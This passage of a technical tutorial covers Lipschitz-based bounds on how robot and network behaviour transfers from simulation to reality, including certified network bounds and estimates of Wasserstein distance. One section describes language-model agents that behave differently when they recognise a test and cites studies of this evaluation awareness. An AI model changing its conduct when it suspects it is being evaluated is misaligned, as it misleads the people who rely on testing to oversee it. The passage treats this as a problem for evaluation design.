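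*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) warns that smoothing can change the original objective even when the gradient of the smoothed objective is correct. Where the noise enters also matters, because smoothing the dynamics of each step generally gives a different problem from averaging the score of whole runs, as *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026) points out. A bound for the real robot can rely only on noise that also acts on that robot.

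### Chaotic motion

The bounds can also fail when every step is smooth, if small differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, measure this growth with the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. The distance between two runs that start close together is roughly proportional to e^(λt) at time t. Because K is the largest stretch in any one step and λ is a long-run rate, a few steep steps can make K large without making λ positive.

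For a deterministic policy, Wang and colleagues show that the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state if λ is below −log γ. Above this threshold, they can guarantee only Hölder continuity with exponent −log γ / λ. Maran and colleagues found the same limit with log K in place of λ. For γ = 0.99, the threshold corresponds to differences that grow by about 1% per step.

The same result holds for the total score as a function of the policy's parameters. A small change in the parameters alters every step of a run, much as a simulator error does, so the result probably carries over to transfer from simulation. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, Wang and colleagues estimated an exponent of about 0.43. If simulator errors had the same exponent, making them ten times smaller would reduce the change in score by a factor of only 2.7. For an inverted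 pendulum, which is not chaotic, the score behaved like a Lipschitz function.

These experiments cannot show a true fractal, because they approximate the endless run by its first 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues note that the score is smooth for finite runs with differentiable dynamics. Its slopes can still be too steep to be useful. Chaos is harmless if the score does not depend on the states that diverge. For example, a constant cost gives a flat landscape.

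In an example from Wang and colleagues, a policy multiplies the state by a factor above 1 and adds a random push between θ and 2θ. The state starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1. Removing the push changes the action distribution by 1.5θ in W1. For a factor of 1.1 and γ = 0.95, a push with θ = 0.001 raises the total cost by at least 0.46. Making θ a hundred times smaller reduces the W1 distance by the same factor, but the minimum rise in cost becomes only about 12 times smaller. The bound fails because the total cost has no finite Lipschitz constant. Wang and colleagues call W1 too "coarse" to capture this behaviour, but it measures the difference in actions correctly.

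Shorter runs give tighter bounds. With K = 1.1, the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most 16 times the reward's when 10 steps remain, and at most 138,000 times when 100 steps remain. To use the smaller constant throughout a long task, engineers would have to restart the simulation from the measured real state every 10 steps. Feedback that stabilizes the motion also helps, because it reduces K.

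Randomness in the policy's actions also helps, but too much of it erases good solutions. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, show that averaging over Gaussian actions smooths the long-run value of an action in the way that heat spreads through a material. Noise with a standard deviation of half a ripple's wavelength reduces the ripple to 0.7% of its height, while the same noise leaves a ripple ten times as wide at 95% of its height. In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot failed to learn to stand with either too little or too much noise. They argue that the best policies for a quadrotor lie on a narrow spike, which the noise flattens.

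They also prove that a policy with noisy actions can't be a strict local optimum if the optimizer can change the noise level. Training therefore tends to remove the randomness that makes the score smooth. If engineers then deploy the policy without noise, a bound for the noisy version does not cover it.

### Compounding error in imitation

Feedback stabilizes the motion only if it is right for the real dynamics. Suppose a system multiplies its offset by either 1.1 or −1.1 at each step, and the policy adds k times the offset without knowing which. With k = −1.1, the offset vanishes in one step in the first system but grows by a factor of 2.2 per step in the second. No fixed k keeps the growth below 1.1 in both. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) uses an example of this form to explain why small errors can grow when a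 policy learns only from an expert's demonstrations.

Their main theorem concerns systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. They construct two systems that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations, although each system's expert would destabilize the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the data closely destabilizes at least one of them. After H steps, the expected extra cost is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. For 100 steps, the factor 1.05^H is about 130. If the systems may be unstable without control, the factor is 2^H, and no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid it.

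Simchowitz and colleagues link the stability of a learned policy to Lipschitz constants. Suppose the effect of a disturbance under the policy shrinks at least as fast as C·ρ^t, with ρ below 1, the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π, and the cost of each step has Lipschitz constant 1. Then the total cost that follows an action changes by at most C(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ) per unit of change in state or action. For C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L_π = 0.1, this bound is 21, and the imitation error can't compound exponentially. But a learner who doesn't know the dynamics can't confirm that the policy is stable.

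The same problem can occur with a simulator, which may reproduce every demonstrated run and still mispredict what happens when the robot leaves the demonstrated path. A policy that is stable in simulation may therefore be unstable in reality. This does not contradict the earlier bounds, because Δ also covers states away from the path.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' experiments on their difficult example, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the cost of actual runs rose. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but these errors didn't accumulate, and random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works if the expert stabilizes the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough. The bound on the extra cost then grows only linearly with the number of steps.

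*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two practical remedies. With action chunking, the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the state in between. If the system is stable without feedback, a long enough chunk gives errors time to fade. Robot arms often meet this condition because a low-level controller keeps them at the commanded position.

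For less stable systems, engineers can add noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data include recoveries. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert for corrections. Engineers must apply both remedies before training. If the policy is already trained, they would need to test how the real system responds to disturbances.

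### Pixels, features and bisimulation

A poor metric can make the bound vacuous even for a simple task. In greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1 and straight-line distance, a small obstacle that turns nine white pixels black moves the image by a distance of 3, while a harmless 0.1 drop in brightness across the whole image moves it by 10. If a scorer gives 1 without the obstacle and 0 with it, its Lipschitz constant is at least 1/3. If real images match the simulated ones except that every pixel is darker by 0.1, W1 is 10 and the bound is at least 3.3, even if overall brightness has no effect on the score.

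Learned features can remove such irrelevant differences. If a network φ turns images into features and the scorer applies a function g only to those features, the basic inequality holds with the Lipschitz constant of g and the W1 distance between the feature distributions. The change in brightness would not affect a feature that gives the position of the nearest obstacle. But if the feature kept only average brightness, it would hardly register the obstacle, and the scorer could not rate the obstacle correctly even though the inequality would still hold for the scorer's output.

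Bisimulation metrics define distance by what happens next. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a definition by Ferns, Panangaden and Precup. With its weight set equal to γ, it reads

d(s, u) = max over a of [(1 − γ)·|r(s, a) − r(u, a)| + γ·W1(p(·|s, a), p(·|u, a))],

where r is the reward and W1 uses d itself as its metric. Two states are therefore close if every action brings similar rewards now and leads to states that are close in the same sense. Static on a television in the background contributes nothing to this distance.

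This metric makes the best achievable value Lipschitz with constant 1/(1 − γ), whatever the dynamics. The proof uses value iteration, which starts from a value of zero everywhere. If the current values have a constant of at most 1/(1 − γ), the updated values of two states differ by at most

max over a of [|r(s, a) − r(u, a)| + γ·W1/(1 − γ)] = d(s, u)/(1 − γ),

so the constant holds at every update and in the limit. No condition on γK is necessary.

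Suppose one state earns 1 at every step forever, while another earns 1 for n steps and nothing afterwards. The distance between them is γ^n. For γ = 0.95 and n = 50, the distance is 0.077. The first state's value is 20, and the second's is lower by 0.077/0.05, or about 1.5. Two images that look identical but lead to these two futures are therefore a positive distance apart.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the maximum over actions can make the bisimulation metric overly pessimistic. A difference counts in full even if it appears only after an action that no sensible policy would take. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) describes a version by Castro that is based only on the behaviour of one policy. This version suits a bound for a fixed policy, but its distances may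 be wrong once an optimizer changes the policy.

Bisimulation also ignores differences between states that don't affect rewards. If the reward counts delivered parcels, and the robot can scratch the furniture without affecting deliveries, rooms that differ only in scratches are at distance zero. A safety scorer that gives those rooms different scores then has no finite Lipschitz constant. If all rewards in the data are zero, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the definition, and a network trained to match that distance may give every state the same features.

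Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) study such failures in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* and recommend limiting the size of the features, adding rewards generated during training, and regularizing the feature space. Bertran, Talbott and colleagues (2022) write in *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* that accurate, unbiased and scalable estimates of bisimulation metrics have been hard to obtain for continuous states and actions. Their variant allows unbiased estimates and improves results on control tasks with visual distractions.

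When a model moves from simulation to reality, the metric must also compare simulated states with real ones. A metric computed in the simulator is undefined for real images that the simulator cannot produce. Extending it to those images requires knowing what happens after them in reality, which the bound was supposed to predict.

### Models that react to signs of a test

A language model acting as an agent may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a test and a real task are 0.01 apart under the chosen metric, perhaps differing only in that the test uses an obviously invented company name. If the model's behaviour scores 1 in the test and 0 in the real task, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 100. A bound that uses a smaller constant, estimated from tests alone, would be wrong.

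*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) found that models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being evaluated, and it reported causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such recognition as increasingly common and as an obstacle to testing before release. The studies measured recognition and behaviour rather than rates of change, so applying Lipschitz bounds to their findings is an inference.

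The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real tasks. The total variation distance (TV) between the two limits how much the model's average behaviour can change. If tests and real tasks are equally frequent, the best possible guess about which is which is correct with probability (1 + TV)/2. If no method could guess correctly more than 55% of the time, TV would be at most 0.1, and the average of any behaviour score between 0 and 1 could differ by at most 0.1 between tests and real tasks, however sharply the model reacts to a cue.

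It is hard to prove that no method can separate tests from real tasks. If one classifier fails to separate them, the model may still find a cue that the classifier missed. Cues also accumulate over long tasks. If each input independently has a 1% chance of revealing a test, 100 inputs have a 63% chance of revealing it. Replaying recorded real tasks removes many cues, but once the model takes an action that is not in the recording, the test has to simulate the response.

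## Measuring and limiting the Lipschitz constant of a network

The braking scorer's Lipschitz constant was easy to find because its definition states the slope. A trained network has thousands to billions of weights, and nobody can read its steepest slope from them. The bounds on transfer are guaranteed to hold only when computed with a certified upper bound, which is a number at least as large as the true constant. A smaller number may be a good estimate, but bounds computed with it may fail.

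### Sampled gradients and exact computation

If a scorer is differentiable on a convex region of inputs, its Lipschitz constant there equals the largest norm of its gradient. Engineers can estimate this constant by computing the gradient at many inputs and taking the largest norm, but the result is only a lower bound because the scorer may be steeper between the samples. Suppose a scorer is flat over a 10-metre range of stopping distances, except for one millimetre in which it falls evenly from 1 to 0. A random point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in that millimetre, so 1,000 random points all miss it about 90% of the time. The engineers would then report a constant of 0 instead of 1,000 per metre.

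CLEVER samples gradients around one input and fits an extreme-value distribution to extrapolate to the maximum, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) describe in their survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the result can still be too low. *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) accepts such estimates as a general indication of robustness but not as certificates.

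Engineers can compute the exact Lipschitz constant only for small networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that the problem is NP-hard even for two layers of weights with ReLU activations, where relu(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Trying every on-off pattern of the neurons takes up to 2^n calculations for n neurons, as *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) notes. For larger networks, engineers must accept an upper bound that exceeds the true constant.

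### The product of layer norms

Many networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying an activation function. Multiplying by a matrix W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Since each layer acts on the output of the one before, the constants multiply:

L ≤ ‖W_1‖ · ‖W_2‖ · … · ‖W_n‖.

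Ten layers of norm 1.5 give a bound of about 58, and twenty give about 3,300. In a residual network, each block adds its input to its output, so a block with internal constant c has a total constant of at most 1 + c. Twenty blocks with c = 1 give a bound of about a million.

Engineers usually compute the spectral norm by power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the length of W times the vector approaches the spectral norm from below. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 2, starting halfway between the axes gives successive estimates of 2.55, 2.86, 2.97 and 2.99. Because these are underestimates, a strict certificate needs a margin for the remaining error. For convolutions, whose full matrix is often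 too large to store, Scaman and Virmaux perform the same multiplications through automatic differentiation.

The product of the layer norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant even for a tiny network. The function relu(x) − relu(−x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network can compute it with a first layer that maps x to (x, −x) and a second layer that subtracts the second activated value from the first. Each layer has norm √2, so the product is 2. A slope of 2 would require both neurons to be active at once, but at most one is active for any x.

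The product also overestimates the Lipschitz constant of a deep network when the direction one layer stretches most is not the one the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that if these directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction, the product is too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or about 100 for a network with five layers of weights. Their method, SeqLip, takes the alignment of neighbouring layers into account. For larger layers, it relies on a greedy search that can miss the maximum, so the result is no longer strictly guaranteed to be an upper bound.

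### Upper and lower bounds on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of several depths and compared the product with lower bounds. For networks with two inputs, a fine grid search comes close to the true constant. For the digit classifier, they used simulated annealing, a random search that probably underestimates the constant.

| Trained network | Product of layer norms | SeqLip | Best lower bound |
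|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, two inputs | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 10 layers, two inputs | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| 10-layer convolutional classifier of digits | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 108 |

Suppose the ten-layer network with two inputs were a scorer with outputs between 0 and 1, and W1 were 0.01. According to the grid search, its average score could change by at most about 0.17. The bound from the product would be 192, which is vacuous because the average can't change by more than 1.

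The gap is far wider for large image classifiers. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the product with sampled gradients for ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, and found that the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already about 10^27 before training.

Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled value is much closer to the constant that matters on realistic inputs. In a small classifier with two inputs, the largest gradient on the training data was 135.8, a dense search of a million points found 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet18, an image network, they mixed the images that had the steepest gradients and found that the mixtures' gradients were larger, but by less than a factor of two. These results are good evidence about inputs that resemble the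 training data, but weaker evidence for transfer, because real camera images may lie outside the region that simulated images and their mixtures cover.

A lower bound on L can still rule out a useful guarantee. If the largest sampled gradient times W1 exceeds the range of the scores, then L · W1 does too, however accurately L is calculated.

### Semidefinite and local bounds

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, gives tighter certified bounds by considering the layers together. For two inputs, let u be the difference between the values that enter a neuron's activation function and v the difference between the values that leave it. ReLU's slope is never below 0 or above 1, so v lies between 0 and u, and v(u − v) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ and nonnegative weights λ_i, one per neuron, such that

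‖Δf‖² + 2 Σ λ_i v_i(u_i − v_i) ≤ ρ‖Δx‖²

for every change in input Δx and every set of values v_i, with Δf the resulting change in output. Since the sum is never negative for the real network, ‖Δf‖ is at most √ρ · ‖Δx‖, so √ρ is a certified bound. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve.

Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a more accurate version with extra weights for pairs of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample in which this version accepts an arbitrarily small constant for a function shaped like a cosine. Only the versions with one weight per neuron or one per layer are therefore suitable for certification. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restates the theorem in the per-neuron form.

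On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, per-neuron LipSDP gave smaller bounds than SeqLip and another earlier method. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that their bounds almost equal the true constants, but they compare them with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. That norm need not be a lower bound on the true constant, because using it amounts to assuming that every neuron can be active at once. For relu(x) − relu(−x), the norm is 2, twice the true constant. Per-neuron LipSDP also gives 2, so the two numbers can agree even when both are too large.

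Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP calculation took about 12 minutes for one hidden layer of 3,000 neurons. It took about as long for 500 layers of 100 neurons, which they split into five-layer pieces. They then multiplied the constants of the pieces, which brings back some of the looseness of the ordinary product. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) breaks the main constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that methods based on LipSDP generally still scale much worse than the ordinary product.

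Local bounds hold only in a neighbourhood of a given input. Fast-Lip, a method in the survey by Luo and colleagues, first finds which ReLU neurons are always on or always off in that neighbourhood, so only the remaining neurons contribute uncertainty. For example, for inputs between 1.5 and 2.5, relu(x) is always on and relu(−x) is always off, so the bound for relu(x) − relu(−x) is exactly 1. LipMIP, also in the survey, uses integer programming to compute exact Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks for some metrics, but its running time can grow exponentially.

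A local bound near simulated inputs is not enough for transfer. It must hold along the whole line between each simulated input and the real input paired with it. If L(X, Y) is the largest slope on that line, the proof for a fixed scorer gives

|E_real[f] − E_sim[f]| ≤ E[L(X, Y) · d(X, Y)]

for any coupling, with d the straight-line distance. This can be far smaller than the global bound when the steep parts of the scorer lie elsewhere. But to use it, engineers need to know where the real inputs are.

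### Limiting the constant in training

Engineers can also build or train a network so that its Lipschitz constant stays small. Some methods guarantee an upper bound on it, while others only make a small constant more likely.

| Method | What it does | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Keeps every weight between −c and c | Yes, but usually loose |
| Spectral normalization | Divides each matrix by its spectral norm | Yes, if the norm is accurate |
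| Gradient penalty | Penalizes steep gradients at sampled inputs | No |
| Orthogonal layers with sorting activations | Uses steps that preserve the length of a vector | Yes |
| Direct parameterization | Computes weights by a formula that always satisfies a certificate | Yes |

Arjovsky and colleagues used weight clipping for the Wasserstein GAN, which keeps every weight between −c and c. An m × n matrix with such entries has a spectral norm of at most c√(mn), so for a 100 × 100 matrix, c = 0.01 guarantees a norm of at most 1. But a matrix of this size with random entries of ±0.01 has a norm of only about 0.2, and ten such layers shrink every difference between inputs at least ten-million-fold. A larger c avoids this but weakens the guarantee. With c = 0.1, the limit is 10 per layer and 10^10 for ten layers.

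Spectral normalization limits each layer's spectral norm, and the product of these norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. If power iteration underestimates each norm by 1%, a ten-layer network may have a constant of about 1.1 instead of 1, so the certificate needs a more accurate final calculation of the norms. Dividing the whole matrix by its norm also shrinks singular values that were already within the limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) introduces "spectral soft cap", which mainly reduces the singular values near or above the limit.

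A gradient penalty adds a term such as (‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)² to the training loss at sampled inputs. The network can still be steep between those inputs, as in the example with the one-millimetre drop. Training on deliberately disturbed inputs has the same weakness. Fazlyab and colleagues found that two such procedures lowered the LipSDP bounds of digit classifiers, but the certificates came from running LipSDP after training.

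Whether a method certifies a bound can also depend on the optimizer. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With the optimizer Muon, each update has a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η, so a matrix of norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − λη) + η after one step, where λ is the strength of the decay. If w is at most 1/λ, the new norm is too, so a matrix that starts within this limit stays within it. The widely used optimizer AdamW has no such limit on its updates, so weight decay with AdamW only encourages small norms.

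Newhouse and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A network trained with Muon and spectral soft cap had a certified upper bound of 15.2 on its Lipschitz constant, compared with 7,619 for one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both reached about 45% accuracy, but the Muon network lost less accuracy when the images were deliberately perturbed. The bounds differ by a factor of about 500, but the true constants may differ by less.

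### Orthogonal layers and sorting

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so its spectral norm is exactly 1. The Cayley transform produces one from any matrix B whose transpose is −B, as (I + B/2)(I − B/2)^(−1), where I is the identity matrix. An optimizer can then change the entries of B freely without breaking the limit, which makes this a direct parameterization. Other direct parameterizations build the LipSDP condition for several layers into the formula, which leaves more freedom than limiting each layer separately. Björck orthogonalization instead moves an existing matrix towards the nearest orthogonal one. In its simplest form, each step replaces a singular value s with (3s − s³)/2, so 0.9 becomes 0.986 and then 0.9997.

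Orthogonal matrices alone do not solve the problem, because ReLU discards part of the signal. Suppose a scorer has to penalize deviations from a target equally in both directions, like |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With one hidden ReLU layer and two matrices of norm at most 1, the slopes on the two sides can differ by at most 1. The steepest symmetric penalty is therefore |x|/2, even though the certificate allows a constant of 1.

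A sorting activation puts the numbers in each small group in order. It never increases the distance between two inputs, and it discards only the numbers' original order. For example, a network can compute |x| exactly by forming the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting it so that the larger number comes first, subtracting the second from the first, and dividing by √2. Both matrices have norm 1. Sorting therefore removes a limitation that comes from the certificate rather than from the task.

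### Accuracy and rescaling

The task can also require a scorer with a large Lipschitz constant. If two inputs are a distance d apart and their correct ratings differ by r, a scorer with constant L must be wrong by at least (r − L·d)/2 on one of them. Suppose a wall stands at 13 metres, so a stop at 12.9 metres should score 1 and one at 13.1 metres should score 0. With a constant of 1 per metre, the two ratings can differ by only 0.2, so at least one is wrong by 0.4 or more. No architecture or training method can avoid this error, so engineers can only allow a larger L, choose a metric that puts the two stops further apart, or accept poor ratings near the wall.

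Dividing the output by a number greater than 1 lowers L without improving the scorer. Dividing the stricter braking scorer's ratings by 20 lowers its L from 0.2 to 0.01 per metre, and the bound for a W1 of 1.5 metres from 0.3 to 0.015. But the ratings now range from 0 to 0.05, so the bound is still 30% of the range. A pass mark of 0.8 becomes 0.04, so every stop passes or fails as before.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) uses the same fact in reverse to treat any scorer with constant L as a rescaled scorer with constant 1. A published constant therefore means little without the range of the outputs. The useful comparison is between L · W1 and the difference in score that separates a good result from a bad one.

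### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to bound because of their self-attention layers. For each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image), a self-attention layer computes a weighted average of values derived from all tokens. In the standard version, the weights depend on dot products between tokens. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that this version has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs are unbounded.

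An example shows why. Let three one-dimensional tokens have the values q, a and −a, and let all the layer's weights be 1. At q = 0, the tokens get equal attention weights and the first token's output is 0. If q rises slightly, the attention weight on a increases and the one on −a decreases, so the output rises at a rate of (1 + 2a²)/3. That rate is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) likewise attributes the failure to a variance that can grow without limit.

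Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a squared distance, which makes the layer Lipschitz on all inputs. Another remedy is to limit the inputs, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this is no serious restriction in practice because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. The resulting constant can still be large. Luo and colleagues report a bound by Castin and colleagues that grows roughly with the square of the input radius. For 100 tokens and weight matrices of norm 1 after scaling, this bound is about 39 at a radius of 1 and about 3,500 at a radius of 10.

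Newhouse and colleagues changed the whole architecture to obtain a finite Lipschitz constant. They removed the usual normalization of internal values, scaled down the dot products, and limited the weight matrices throughout training. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average of a block's input and output, so that a block with a constant of 1 does not double the network's constant.

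A transformer with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Model | Certified constant | Training tokens | Accuracy on held-out text |
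|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Matrix norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Matrix norms up to 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Matrix norms up to 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training text, and the calculated Lipschitz constant was too large to guarantee anything. The true constant is probably far smaller. The largest internal value in the last model was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The model therefore operates far from the worst case that the calculation assumes, although small internal values do not prove that the constant is small.

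These constants measure distance by the token whose vector changes most, so they cannot be combined directly with a W1 computed from Euclidean distances between whole inputs. The 2026 architecture in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* has a constant of 1 with respect to one query token when the other tokens stay fixed. It also has a finite constant with respect to the context. A transfer bound would need both constants, because a robot's earlier observations also differ between simulation and reality.

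Engineers can avoid bounding the Lipschitz constant of a large transformer by freezing the transformer and training a small network with a certified constant to score its features. As with other learned features, the bound then uses the small network's constant and the W1 distance between the feature distributions in simulation and in reality.

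## Estimating the distance between simulator and reality from data

A transfer bound needs both a Lipschitz constant and the W1 distance between simulation and reality, and simulation alone cannot determine W1. Suppose the simulated car stops after 10 or 12 metres, with equal probability. The real car might do the same, or it might stop after 11 or 14 metres with equal probability, or always after 30. The simulator's runs are consistent with all three cases, but W1 would be 0, 1.5 or 19 metres respectively. To tell the cases apart, engineers need real data or an assumption in its place.

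*PolySim* (2025), which trains humanoid robots across several physics engines, assumes that a mixture of the engines is strictly closer to reality in W1 than the best single engine, and concludes that the mixture has a smaller sim-to-real gap. The argument shows only that the mixture has a smaller upper bound on the gap. Simulated data cannot test the assumption, and methods that use disagreement among simulators as a stand-in for W1 have the same weakness, because all the simulators may share an error.

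Estimating the distance from real data also requires an assumption, though a milder one. The brake fault in the earlier example of the 110-metre stop adds 1 metre to W1, yet there is a 37% chance that it would not appear in 100 real stops. A rarer fault with a longer stop could add just as much. Engineers can exclude such cases only if they know an upper limit D on the distance between any two outcomes.

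### Estimates from samples

The simplest estimate is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing n simulated outcomes one-to-one with n real ones. Sorting both lists gives this pairing when each outcome is a single quantity, but a computer has to search for it when there are several.

In *Statistical Optimal Transport*, Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) derive the rate at which a sample of n outcomes from a d-dimensional unit cube approaches the distribution it was drawn from. The average W1 distance between them shrinks as n^(−1/2) when d = 1, slightly more slowly when d = 2, and as n^(−1/d) when d > 2. In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) describe n^(−1/d) as the exact rate for a d-dimensional distribution.

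| Dimensions | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 10 | n^(−1/10) | about 1,000 times |
| 20 | n^(−1/20) | about a million times |

One proof cuts the cube into small cells and pairs as much probability as possible within each cell, where no move is longer than the cell's diagonal. It then pairs the remainder within cells twice as wide, and so on. In high dimensions there are so many small cells that most contain no sample point, so most of the probability has to move further.

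A perfect simulator can therefore appear far from reality. If simulated and real outcomes are both spread evenly over the unit cube, two samples of 1,000 are about 0.014 apart in one dimension. In ten dimensions, they are at least about 0.43 apart on average, because that is the typical distance from a point to its nearest neighbour in the other sample. With a million points each, this lower limit is still about 0.22.

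The sample estimate is too high on average in any number of dimensions. By duality, it equals the largest difference in average that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 shows between the two samples, and choosing the function after seeing the data exploits chance differences. An overestimate is still useful as an upper limit. *Optimal sequencing depth for single-cell RNA-sequencing in Wasserstein space* (2024) restates a result of Weed and Bach: the distance between a sample and its distribution exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²/D²). This probability does not depend on the dimension. The same reasoning for two independent samples of size n gives, with 95% confidence,

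W1 ≤ sample estimate + D·√(3/n).

For 1,000 samples in the ten-dimensional cube, D is 3.16 and the added margin is 0.17. The upper limit will therefore be about 0.6 or more, even for a perfect simulator. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the transfer bound is vacuous for any scorer whose Lipschitz constant is above about 1.7.

### Intrinsic dimension and smoothness

Weed and Bach show that the rate at which the error shrinks with more data depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of quantities that can vary independently. This can be much smaller than the number of recorded values. If five quantities determine a camera image of 10,000 pixels, halving the error takes 32 times the data. Independent noise in every pixel raises the intrinsic dimension at distances comparable to the noise.

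*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances* (2021) gives a bound for a generative model fitted to data by minimizing W1. The bound contains a sampling term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), the distance from reality to the best model in the class, a term for noise and a term for contaminated data. More data do not reduce the last three. If none of a simulator's parameter settings matched reality, a simulator fitted in this way would remain some distance from reality however much data were used.

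Smooth distributions are easier to estimate. Chewi and colleagues describe an estimator whose error shrinks as n^(−(s+1)/(d+2s)), where s measures the smoothness of the probability density. For d = 10 and s = 4, halving the error takes about 12 times the data, rather than the roughly 1,000 times needed without smoothness. But this further assumes that the real distribution is smooth, and contact can violate that assumption by concentrating probability at a single value, such as zero velocity.

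### Sliced, smoothed and entropic distances

Several related distances are easier to estimate or compute than W1, but each can differ from it in a known direction. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both distributions onto a line, computes W1 there, and averages the result over all directions. Chewi and colleagues show that its sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Projection never lengthens a distance, so the sliced distance is at most W1, and it can be much smaller. If every real outcome differs from the simulated one by the same shift of length 1, W1 is 1, but the sliced distance is about 0.26 in ten dimensions and 0.08 in a hundred. A transfer bound that used the sliced distance in place of W1 could therefore be false.

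*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) uses a simpler variant for a four-legged robot. Dao and Fern compute W1 separately for each joint and average the results, partly because a reliable high-dimensional estimate would need more real data than is practical. This average is also at most W1, and it ignores how the joints move together. Suppose two joints are at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in simulation and at (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in reality, with equal probability. Each joint has the same distribution in both, so the average is zero, but W1 is 2. Dao and Fern argue that the robot's build, controller and contacts largely determine these correlations, so their changes to the simulator hardly affect the correlations. This may justify using the average to tune a simulator, but it does not make the average an upper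 bound on W1.

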